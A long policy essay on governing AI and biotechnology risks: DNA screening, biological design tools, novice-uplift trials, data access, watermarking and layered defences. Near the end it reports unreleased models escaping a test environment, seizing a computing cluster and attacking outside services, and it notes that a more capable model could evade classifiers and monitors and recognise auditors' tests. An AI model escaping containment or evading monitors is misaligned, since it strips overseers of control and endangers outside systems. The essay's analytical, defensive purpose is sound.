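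In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tried a mild form of mutual checking by testing each other's public models and publishing what they found. A search for hidden loyalties would need much deeper access, including to training data, and companies are reluctant to give that to a competitor.

The racing model is a reason to keep the number of projects low, but the danger of a coup makes it safer to have more than one. Two or three would be a reasonable compromise if they were evenly matched. A project a year ahead might escape its rivals' checks altogether, and two projects could also collude. Separate companies would not be much protection against an elected leader who had won over the best of them. To resist such a leader, courts, legislatures and armed forces would need capable AI of their own, from different suppliers.

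### Monitoring that reveals only violations

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", which would let each official see only the information needed for a particular decision. Something similar already works for DNA orders. SecureDNA, a free screening service, can check an order without learning what it contains:

1. The customer's software cuts the sequence into short pieces and scrambles each one with a random number.
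2. Several servers each apply part of a secret key, so no single server can use the whole key.
3. The software removes its random number and sends the result to a database of dangerous sequences, which are scrambled with the same key.
4. The database reports only whether anything matches.

This keeps a company's research secret and hides the list of dangerous sequences from customers. The confidential checks proposed for AI data centres follow the same principle.

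Targeted monitoring works because the rules can define a violation in advance. A dangerous gene has a known sequence, and a training run either exceeds a limit or doesn't. "Preparing an act of mass destruction" has no such definition, so monitoring for it would require examining nearly everything people do.

A hidden list can also grow beyond its original purpose. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check users' photos against scrambled versions of known child abuse images before the photos reached its servers. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add political material to the list, and that users could not detect the change. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Requiring independent bodies to approve every addition, as with the divided keys, would reduce this danger.

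### Powers that expire

Emergency powers are safer if they end automatically. The Roman Republic limited its dictators to six months, and the rule held for centuries before Julius Caesar became dictator for life. In 2001 the US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the rest. One of the renewed powers, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, lapsed in 2020.

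Expiry dates did help in that case. After Edward Snowden revealed the phone records programme in 2013, a 2015 deadline forced Congress to vote, and it ended the bulk collection. Without the deadline, supporters could have kept the programme going by doing nothing. But a deadline works only if legislators know how officials have used the power, and here they learned it from an illegal leak.

A stricter design would make each renewal harder than the last, perhaps by requiring a larger majority and a published account of every use. It could also build the limit into the equipment, so that a monitoring system would stop working unless several bodies approved it again. This would give an authority time to deal with an emergency while making permanent rule more difficult. It suits temporary dangers, such as a disease outbreak before a vaccine is ready or a software flaw before patches are in place.

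A danger that never went away would need permanent protection. Bostrom would say that narrow checks and temporary powers protect against only some of the dangerous technologies we might invent, and he is right. If anyone could one day kill billions with kitchen equipment, DNA screening would not be enough. But he also recommends starting with partial measures where civilization-destroying technologies seem most likely to emerge, including closer monitoring of laboratories and biological suppliers. These measures require far less power than making everyone wear a camera.

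## Where do the rules for AI and biotechnology leave gaps?

The largest gap is in the design of proteins and genomes. AI laws cover the biggest general-purpose models, and biotechnology laws cover organisms, materials and laboratories, but almost nothing covers the smaller AI models that biologists use as design tools. Few rules limit who can train a model on data about dangerous viruses, and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers appear to have no specific duty to check them. How much these gaps matter depends on how much AI helps. In the best trial so far, chatbots from mid-2025 made no clear difference to beginners in a laboratory, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and models have improved a lot since.

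### From an idea to a living organism

Making a biological product, whether a vaccine or a weapon, takes roughly five stages. Somebody gathers information, designs a protein or organism, obtains materials, does the laboratory work and releases the result. These are the main rules at each stage:

| Stage | United States | European Union | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | California's frontier AI law (state emergency office), for developers of the largest models | AI Act (EU AI Office), for the most capable general-purpose models | No binding rule |
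| Design | No specific rule | AI Act, which reaches few design tools | No specific rule |
| Materials | NSTM-6 for DNA that federally funded researchers buy; select agent rules (health and agriculture departments) for listed pathogens and toxins | Export controls on listed pathogens; Biotech Act, still a proposal | UN Security Council Resolution 1540; export lists of the Australia Group, an informal club of governments |
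| Laboratory work | National Institutes of Health guidelines at institutions it funds; select agent rules | Directives on worker safety and modified microbes (national authorities) | World Health Organization guidance |
| Release | Environment, agriculture or medicines regulator, depending on the product | Directive on releasing modified organisms (national authorities and the Commission) | Cartagena Protocol, which the United States has not joined |

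The rules on release affect only people who ask for permission, which an attacker wouldn't do. Criminal law covers people who don't ask. A 1989 American law made it illegal to develop or possess biological agents for use as weapons, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who hold dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). These laws let police act early against a suspect, but they don't make anyone responsible for identifying suspects.

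NTI ran an exercise about a fictional pandemic in which terrorists had used AI. It concluded that existing security systems are not equipped for such a threat, but it also found several points where somebody could have intervened.

### Why AI laws miss design tools

A biological design tool learns from sequences and structures instead of ordinary text. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, for example, learned to predict the next letter of DNA across a huge range of genomes. Other tools start with a target, such as a protein on a cancer cell, and propose new proteins that should stick to it.

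Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that chatbots and design tools create different risks. Chatbots mainly make existing knowledge easier for beginners to use, while design tools mainly extend what skilled people can do, perhaps including the design of viruses worse than natural ones. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, also treats them as separate threats. The distinction is less clear now than in 2023 because AI agents can operate specialist software, so a beginner might eventually use a design tool without knowing how to run one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines agents' use of such software.

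Compute thresholds miss these tools by a wide margin. A common estimate of the compute used in training is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × units of training data

Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is about a 45th of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, and well below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Evo 2 probably wouldn't count as general-purpose anyway, because the European Commission's guidelines describe such models as ones that generate language, images or video. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

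In the United States, President Biden's AI order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

If restored, that threshold would cover Evo 2 but very few other tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that known training runs for biological models range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations, and describes the supply of good data as a bigger constraint than compute. A small model trained on rare measurements of how mutations help a virus evade immunity could be more dangerous than a large one trained on every known genome. Regulating these tools by what they can do would make more sense, but it would require someone to test them.

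### How many tools have safeguards

Very few developers of biological tools do such tests. Epoch AI searched for papers on biological AI models released since September 2024 and narrowed about 34,000 results to 1,196 models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguard.

Even these low figures depend heavily on the frontier language models in the database. Of those, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models, or about 17 tools. Developers of language models mostly filter requests and answers. Developers of the few biological tools with safeguards more often used extra training or removed dangerous sequences from the data, as Evo 2's developers did. An earlier count of 375 biological tools found safeguards on only about 3%, so there is little sign of progress.

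Epoch AI used language models to extract most of this information. Its staff checked every reported safeguard but not every model recorded as having none, so they may have missed some safeguards. They also didn't measure whether the safeguards work. Many of the models probably don't need any, though. Models for protein engineering and for designing small drug molecules make up nearly half the database, and many of these would be of little use to an attacker.

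RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools for what they could do and how easily someone could misuse them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* classifies 13 as "Red" (high concern) and 15 as "Amber" (each needs its own follow-up). Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity, and eight of the 13 were fully open.

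The researchers chose state-of-the-art tools, so the 23% figure doesn't show how much of all biological AI is dangerous. The index suggests that a regulator could start with a few dozen tools and leave most academic work alone. Because such a list goes out of date, RAND is building an observatory to track new tools and a calculator for developers to estimate their own tool's risk. Both would be voluntary, and the calculator would not certify that a tool is safe.

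### What beginners could do with a chatbot

Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether chatbots can make up for a lack of practical skill. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

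The researchers let 77 people use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received only basic safety training. Three core tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes.

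| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

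The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn from a video what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

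Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the trial can't show how much difference that would make. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and none of the models had the specialist software that agents can now use. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, the participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, simplified tasks, while an attacker would need to set up a laboratory and connect all the steps in secret. The trial is well worth repeating with current models and more people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped pay for this trial, but funders had no authority over its design.

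### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic has judged its recent models more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 sets out the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

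On 1 September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the trial because Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than most of the models tested, and "could meaningfully help" is a precautionary standard that doesn't require proof that beginners can complete the task.

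For CB-2, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours with Mythos 5.2 to work on substitute problems, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

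If 16 hours counts as two working days, the model made this work about seven times faster by the graders' estimate. But the work was reading and analysis, and the low feasibility scores suggest that much of it would not have succeeded in a laboratory. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. He also doubts that this kind of test would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

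Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update in August to the one for new weapons. The update may have had a good reason, since early definitions are often vague, but the company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed. The thresholds also don't apply to other people's design tools, even if an Anthropic model is the easiest way to operate them. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) found that other companies' frameworks list general safeguards without specifying which ones suit biological risks.

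### Data that anyone can train on

If data is what limits biological AI, controlling the most dangerous data might do more than any compute threshold. Very few controls exist now. Epoch AI found that 46% of biological models share their training data, and most of the popular datasets are public. Some exceptions show that access rules can work. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, and 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey still used it. Research agencies also restrict human genetic data to protect patients' privacy.

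In February 2026 a group including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed five "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*. Most biological data would stay completely open. The strictest levels would cover a small amount of new data linking a virus's sequence to properties such as how easily it spreads, and researchers would have to use that data in secure computing systems.

Focusing on new data is sensible because nobody can withdraw what is already public, but it also limits the benefit. A developer can leave viruses out of a model's training, but if the weights are open, other people can add them back. In 2025, James Black and colleagues did this by retraining a version of Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had excluded. The model recovered some of the missing ability, though on one test it was only slightly better than guessing. Data kept only in a secure system is harder to add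 back, and measuring thousands of viral mutations again takes money and a good laboratory.

Scientists have strong reasons to object to broader restrictions. When Chinese researchers published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, vaccine developers started work within days. If a committee had taken a month to approve each user, more people would have died. Restrictions also burden small laboratories and poorer countries most, because they often lack secure computers and staff to fill in applications. The proposal would have to guarantee quick access in an outbreak, and somebody would have to pay for the secure systems.

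### Laboratories without local scientists

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, with robots doing much of the pipetting and measuring. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* counts both protein-design software and platforms that automate laboratory experiments as biological tools. AI can already direct such a laboratory. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned about 36,000 reactions in Ginkgo's automated laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

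Cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments for remote customers, could make the novice trial's results less reassuring, because its participants struggled with physical work that a robot can do more steadily. The laboratories' operators must follow the usual rules on safety and listed pathogens, but neither the United States nor the EU appears to have a rule written for remote customers. A customer could also divide a project between several laboratories so that each part looked harmless.

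Even so, a remote laboratory is easier to watch than a private one because the operator owns the equipment, records every instruction and can refuse a job. Few companies run remote laboratories, so extending the customer checks for DNA orders to them would be fairly cheap. The best time to do this would be before the industry grows.

Private laboratories are a bigger gap. Like NSTM-6, many laboratory safety rules apply only where there is public money. The select agent rules apply to everyone, but cover only listed pathogens and toxins. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose, a possible building violation, coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Investigators found no evidence of a weapons plan, but no biosecurity agency had known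 about the laboratory.

### Warnings that nobody puts together

In a dangerous project, an AI company may see only the questions, a DNA supplier only the order and a cloud laboratory only the experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. No general rule would have required Anthropic to warn DNA suppliers about these scientists.

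Existing rules send reports about AI and DNA orders to different agencies. Reports of serious AI incidents go to the state's emergency office under California's law and to the AI Office under the EU's. Under NSTM-6, DNA screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. An agency that received both kinds of report could notice a pattern that neither reveals alone.

Combining flags from chatbots and DNA suppliers could also reduce false alarms. Suppose a million innocent people use a chatbot and also order DNA. If the chatbot's classifiers wrongly flag 0.05% of them and suppliers wrongly flag 1%, 500 people would be on one list and 10,000 on the other. If the errors were independent, only about five people would be on both. Real errors would overlap much more, because a vaccine researcher is likely to set off both systems. A shared list would therefore still need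 reviewers who understand the science. It would also need strict limits on what else the authorities could use it for.

It would also help screeners judge intent, which they have always done badly. Edward You represented the FBI when officials drafted the 2010 guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he writes that the officials did much less work on why people place orders than on what they order. With hindsight, he would also have invited experts in logistics and customer relationships.

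### Checking who uses the tools

Vetted access lets a developer offer a powerful tool to people with a good reason to use it. In *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, NTI outlines its proposed framework for biological tools, in which the developer decides how risky the tool is, sets levels of access to match and checks that users are legitimate. Rivera's (2025) *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a report for an association of engineering biologists, also begins with access controls.

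Anthropic offers the same general model with different safeguards under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, while biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable's safeguards have also blocked harmless science. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, though it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut is a useful measure of how much the safeguards had hindered researchers, since the company evidently thought it could remove most of the blocks without much added risk. Outsiders can't easily check such decisions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with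 BioTIER* found that models' scores on its safeguard test change from one day to the next, so a single evaluation is soon outdated.

Universities make most biological AI models, and few of them could run a programme to verify users. If 5,000 people asked to use a free academic tool and each check cost $40, the total would be $200,000, enough to employ a researcher for a year or two. One shared service for many tools would be much cheaper. Sentinel Bio is supporting a customer-checking scheme called BioTrust. It would be sensible for developers, data archives and DNA suppliers to accept the same credentials.

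Another objection is that scientists need to inspect a tool to find its errors and reproduce its results. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. The company released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights. This compromise satisfied many users, but it shows how strongly the field expects openness. Restrictions on every biological model would lose the support of the people who have to follow them, so they should probably apply only to tools like those on RAND's Red list.

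### A watermark for designed proteins

Google DeepMind has tried to help DNA suppliers recognise designs from trustworthy tools. Kohli, Stutz and colleagues (2026), in *SynthID Bio*, announced a family of watermarks for biology in September. In simplified form, the one for protein sequences works like this:

1. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. At many positions in a new design, several kinds would work about equally well.
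2. A secret key marks some of the suitable choices as favoured, and the design tool picks those more often.
3. A customer orders DNA that encodes the protein. The supplier translates the DNA into amino acids and uses the key to count the favoured ones.
4. If there are many more than chance would produce, the design almost certainly came from a tool with the watermark.

Suppose that half the choices are favoured. An unmarked protein of 100 amino acids would have about 50 favoured ones, and the chance of it having 75 or more would be about one in 3.5 million. For an unmarked chain of 20, the chance of having 15 or more would be about one in 48, so short designs are harder to identify.

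DeepMind tested watermarked and unwatermarked proteins designed to bind to three medically important targets. The watermarked proteins worked as often and bound as tightly as the unwatermarked ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's SynthID Bio can watermark AI-designed protein binders without breaking them*). In early work with Evo 2, bacteriophages with watermarked genomes also functioned.

The watermark doesn't stop anyone from designing something dangerous. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* argues that it is useful as a sign of assurance, provided that the tools that add it have other safeguards. Suppliers could then quickly approve marked orders for unfamiliar sequences and spend more time on unmarked ones. A missing watermark would mean very little, because natural proteins and the output of most existing tools don't have one.

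Live Science's *Scientists can now 'watermark' AI-generated proteins to deter bioweapon creation* reports experts' warnings that AI can also remove the watermark. DeepMind accepts that deliberate tampering is an unsolved problem. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* adds that altering a protein may damage its watermark, which would make the design harder to trace. But if suppliers treat the watermark as a sign of trust, removing it only makes them examine an attacker's order more closely. Forging the watermark would help an attacker much more, so suppliers should keep screening marked orders, and somebody has to decide who holds the watermarking keys.

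### What legislators could add

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening and record-keeping compulsory. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* lists David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, among the other signatories. Two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed.

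The letter presents the evidence carefully. It notes that AI systems outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed", which fits the novice trial. It also makes a good argument for keeping records. A series of orders can be dangerous even if no single sequence looks suspicious, and investigators can trace such a series only if suppliers have kept their files. FAI, which helped organise the letter, stresses its broad support.

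That breadth is partly because the letter makes no demands of AI companies, such as testing design tools, restricting data or reporting suspicious users. Compulsory screening would still help regardless of which tool an attacker used, but it would leave the design stage unchanged. The letter also invites states to consider their own rules. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by another signatory, argues that people could easily get round a patchwork of state laws, and that a federal standard without audits or penalties would amount to voluntary advice.

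The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes penalties but has a similar gap. Most of it aims to help the health biotechnology industry, for example by speeding up clinical trials, though it also supports biodefence. Its rules against misuse mainly concern DNA synthesis, so a university that published a dangerous design tool could fall outside both the Biotech Act and the AI Act. The Biotech Act is still a proposal, so legislators have time to add a duty to assess the riskiest tools before release. Such a narrow duty would affect a few dozen developers and exempt more than a thousand other models.

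## How do the four approaches compare when combined?

The four approaches protect against largely different dangers, so combining several is safer than relying on one. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because in any particular case some measures don't apply, and those that do often depend on the same agency, supplier or assumption. Technical safeguards and shared defences provide most of the protection against a small group seeking a biological weapon. An agreement would matter most between two states racing to automate AI research, but few of the tools for verifying compliance exist yet.

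| | International coordination | Technical safeguards | Distributed power | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | States that race or build weapons | Misuse by individuals and small groups, theft of models | Attacks that get past other controls, abuse of power by one government or company | Careless or dishonest companies |
| Who must act | Rival governments | AI developers, chipmakers, DNA suppliers | Thousands of building owners, software maintainers and health agencies | Auditors, and companies or legislators who give them access |
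| What outsiders can check | Declared chips and large sites now, the use of chips perhaps later | Whether filters and screening tools catch test cases | Patches, air filters, respirator stocks | Whether a company followed its rules, and less reliably how its models behave |
| Typical failure | A member cheats and nobody punishes it | The attacker uses an open model or a supplier that doesn't screen | Defences arrive late, or only in rich places | Auditors please the company that pays them |
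| How fast it ages | Treaties last decades, their compute limits a few years | Months for AI filters, a few years for DNA screening | Slowly for clean air, within months for software | Within days or weeks if the model changes |
| Harm it could do | Leaked secrets, a bad rule that is hard to repeal | Blocked research, a remote off switch that someone abuses | Attackers get the same tools | False reassurance, leaked secrets |

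Shared defences can still work after an attacker has got past everything else, and nobody has to identify the attacker first. But they need the most people to act. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that this is partly why governments neglect them. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, but building shared defences takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

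### A small group seeking a biological weapon

Suppose that a few people want to start an epidemic and use AI to make up for what they don't know.

1. They ask an AI model for help. If the model runs on its developer's servers, it may refuse, a classifier may block the answer, and staff may notice a pattern in the requests. Audits help indirectly, because an auditor may have found a weak filter months earlier. With an open-weight model, almost all of this is idle. Only the filtering of training data might still help.
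2. They try to get DNA and other materials. Screening works if their supplier does it, but American policy doesn't require it for sales to privately funded buyers. Monrad and colleagues also warn that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have made current screening protocols less adequate, and they are funding improvements.
3. They do the laboratory work. None of the four approaches does much here unless the group hires an outside laboratory that checks its customers. The main obstacle is the group's own lack of skill.
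4. They release the result. Every measure meant to stop them has now failed, and what matters is how quickly somebody detects the outbreak and how many buildings, workers and hospitals are ready for it.

International coordination plays no direct part in most of this scenario, because the Biological Weapons Convention binds states, not the group. It could still help indirectly by getting more countries to require screening. The United States and China might find this easier than limiting their own AI, because neither gains if terrorists start a pandemic. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays from an American–Chinese dialogue on whether the two governments could coordinate against such misuse.

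The biggest gap is at the laboratory stage, and AI may widen it. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues in a 2026 report on automated AI research that attackers mostly lack information and know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take much longer to provide.

### Two states racing to automate AI research

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development. Their main worry was AI that does AI research. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate this research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing over 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP finds only limited evidence that automation has sped up progress so far, but the American and Chinese governments might still each come to believe that the other is close to full automation.

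Each government first needs to know what its own companies are doing, which it can learn from audits and incident reports. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours. Each government would have to rely mostly on its spies to learn about the other country.

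Export controls also work at this stage, but they slow only the country that is behind in chips. IFP wants the United States to tighten the controls to gain time, and also to draw up joint guidelines with China for managing the risks. China has reason to be suspicious of that combination, because an agreement to slow down would also preserve the American lead.

Of the four approaches, only an agreement could slow both countries. IFP proposes a much milder agreement than MIRI's treaty. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would consider giving it incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Progress might still be faster than it is today.

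This milder agreement would be harder to verify than a halt, because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology to check this. Without that technology, an agreement meant to control the pace of AI development could end up stopping it, because a pause is easier to verify.

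*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect violations. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each of the six should eventually be able to expose a violation on its own. The three that depend on people need little new technology, but the technical ones still have unsolved problems.

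Automating AI research weakens the methods that are ready. A laboratory that has handed most of its research to AI has fewer employees who might talk, and those who remain may understand less of the work. Whistleblowers and interviews would therefore become less useful just as the race became more dangerous, so the technical methods would have to be ready by then.

If one country did succeed suddenly, only the safeguards inside the laboratory would act within hours, because auditors and diplomats are too slow. Well-patched software elsewhere would limit what an escaped model could do, and rival projects of similar ability would make it harder for the winner to dominate the others. None of the four approaches deals well with a secret site that spies have missed, or with a model that its own developer can't control.

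### Why layers protect less than they seem to

Safety engineers often compare protective measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. If four independent layers each stop half of all attempts, the share that gets through is:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 6.25%

Now suppose that one attempt in ten defeats every layer at once, through some weakness they share. The four layers work as before on the other nine:

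10% + (90% × 6.25%) = about 15.6%

Adding a fifth layer of the same quality would lower this only to 12.8%, and no number of extra layers could bring it below 10%. Halving the shared weakness instead would lower it to 10.9%, so reducing a weakness the layers share can help more than adding another layer.

Counting four layers is also optimistic. In the biological case, perhaps two would be fully active before the release, which would let 25% of attempts through, or 32.5% with the shared weakness. A group that is refused but not reported can also keep trying. With a 6.25% chance each time, ten independent attempts would give it a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a strong argument for reporting suspicious attempts as well as blocking them, and Monrad and colleagues want to develop better ways to pass such warnings to the police.

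*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in only one of ten billion cases. If they always failed together, the ten would be no better than one. The paper then examines which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven real techniques for making AI systems safe. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models shared almost all their weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of techniques, but companies rely heavily on one of those three, training on human feedback.

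Several of these techniques are vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability. Some use people or an older model to judge a new model's answers, which stops working if the new model is far more capable than its judge. The same jump could defeat measures that seem unrelated, because a much better model might evade classifiers, find flaws in monitoring equipment and recognise every test an auditor gives it. The jump would also leave defenders less time to patch their software.

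The US Commerce Department is another possible shared weakness. It runs the export controls on chips and contains NIST, which will test DNA screeners, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. The FRONTIER Act would have the department license AI auditors. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, advise on export controls, test models for biological risks and help lead verification work, with a budget of at least $84 million a year. It makes sense to put these jobs where the experts are, but one budget dispute, or one commerce secretary who disliked regulation, could then weaken chip controls, DNA screening and audits at once.

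Suppliers can create the same problem. Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips outside China and also provides the software that reports their location and the confidential computing that can protect model weights. A serious flaw in its hardware could undermine all of these. Using different suppliers and agencies and testing in more than one country would help, but duplication costs money and experts are scarce.

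Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. To find the chance of extinction, they multiply the chances that each fails. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, and they suggest asking which is cheapest to halve. A large budget is usually best spent on all three, because the cheap improvements to any one run out.

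They also warn about events that weaken every layer without causing a catastrophe themselves. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced so many planes to divert to this one that crews could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A regional war could similarly weaken containment by ending inspections, diverting money and stopping governments from sharing warnings.

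### Delay, detect, defend

Layers also have to be ready at the right time. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022), proposed an order for measures against engineered pandemics. He warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might be able to start one. Some of them would want mass death for its own sake, so threats of punishment wouldn't deter them.

*Delay* comes first because the other measures take years to build. Governments would agree to stop experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, much as they agreed to stop nuclear tests. They would make laboratories insure against catastrophic accidents and require all DNA suppliers to screen orders. Esvelt thought universal screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

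*Detect* means looking for new viruses by sequencing everything in samples from places such as airports and aircraft. He estimated that a full system would cost a couple of billion dollars a year.

*Defend* means preventing infection without waiting for a vaccine. Workers who supply food, water, power, policing and healthcare would get respirators protective enough for them to keep going to work during a very deadly outbreak. Buildings would get germicidal light. Esvelt doesn't rely on vaccines because they may not arrive in time, even if developers meet the 100-day target. The omicron variant of Covid had infected about a quarter of Americans 100 days after scientists sequenced it.

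The order makes sense because delay eventually fails. Information spreads, and nobody can recall it. The plan works only if:

time gained by delay > time needed to install detection and defence

Four years into Esvelt's decade, governments have made more progress on delay than on defence. The United States has adopted a screening policy, but most wastewater programmes still test for known pathogens, and far-UVC lamps are rare.

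Two of Esvelt's assumptions are open to dispute. He thinks published protocols have largely replaced hands-on skill, but few beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks, with or without AI. However, his estimate of about 30,000 capable people is for scientists with doctorates, whom the trial didn't test. He also says the delaying measures would hardly affect useful science. Researchers who search for dangerous animal viruses to prepare for natural outbreaks would disagree. Esvelt answers that most of those viruses would never have infected people, so listing the dangerous ones helps attackers more than doctors.

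### Is there an equivalent for AI?

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, so society also has to adapt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available for this the adaptation buffer, the delay before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. For some kinds of misuse, developers can use this time by keeping a new model private while they test what it can do and fix whatever it could attack. Project Glasswing followed roughly this plan for software.

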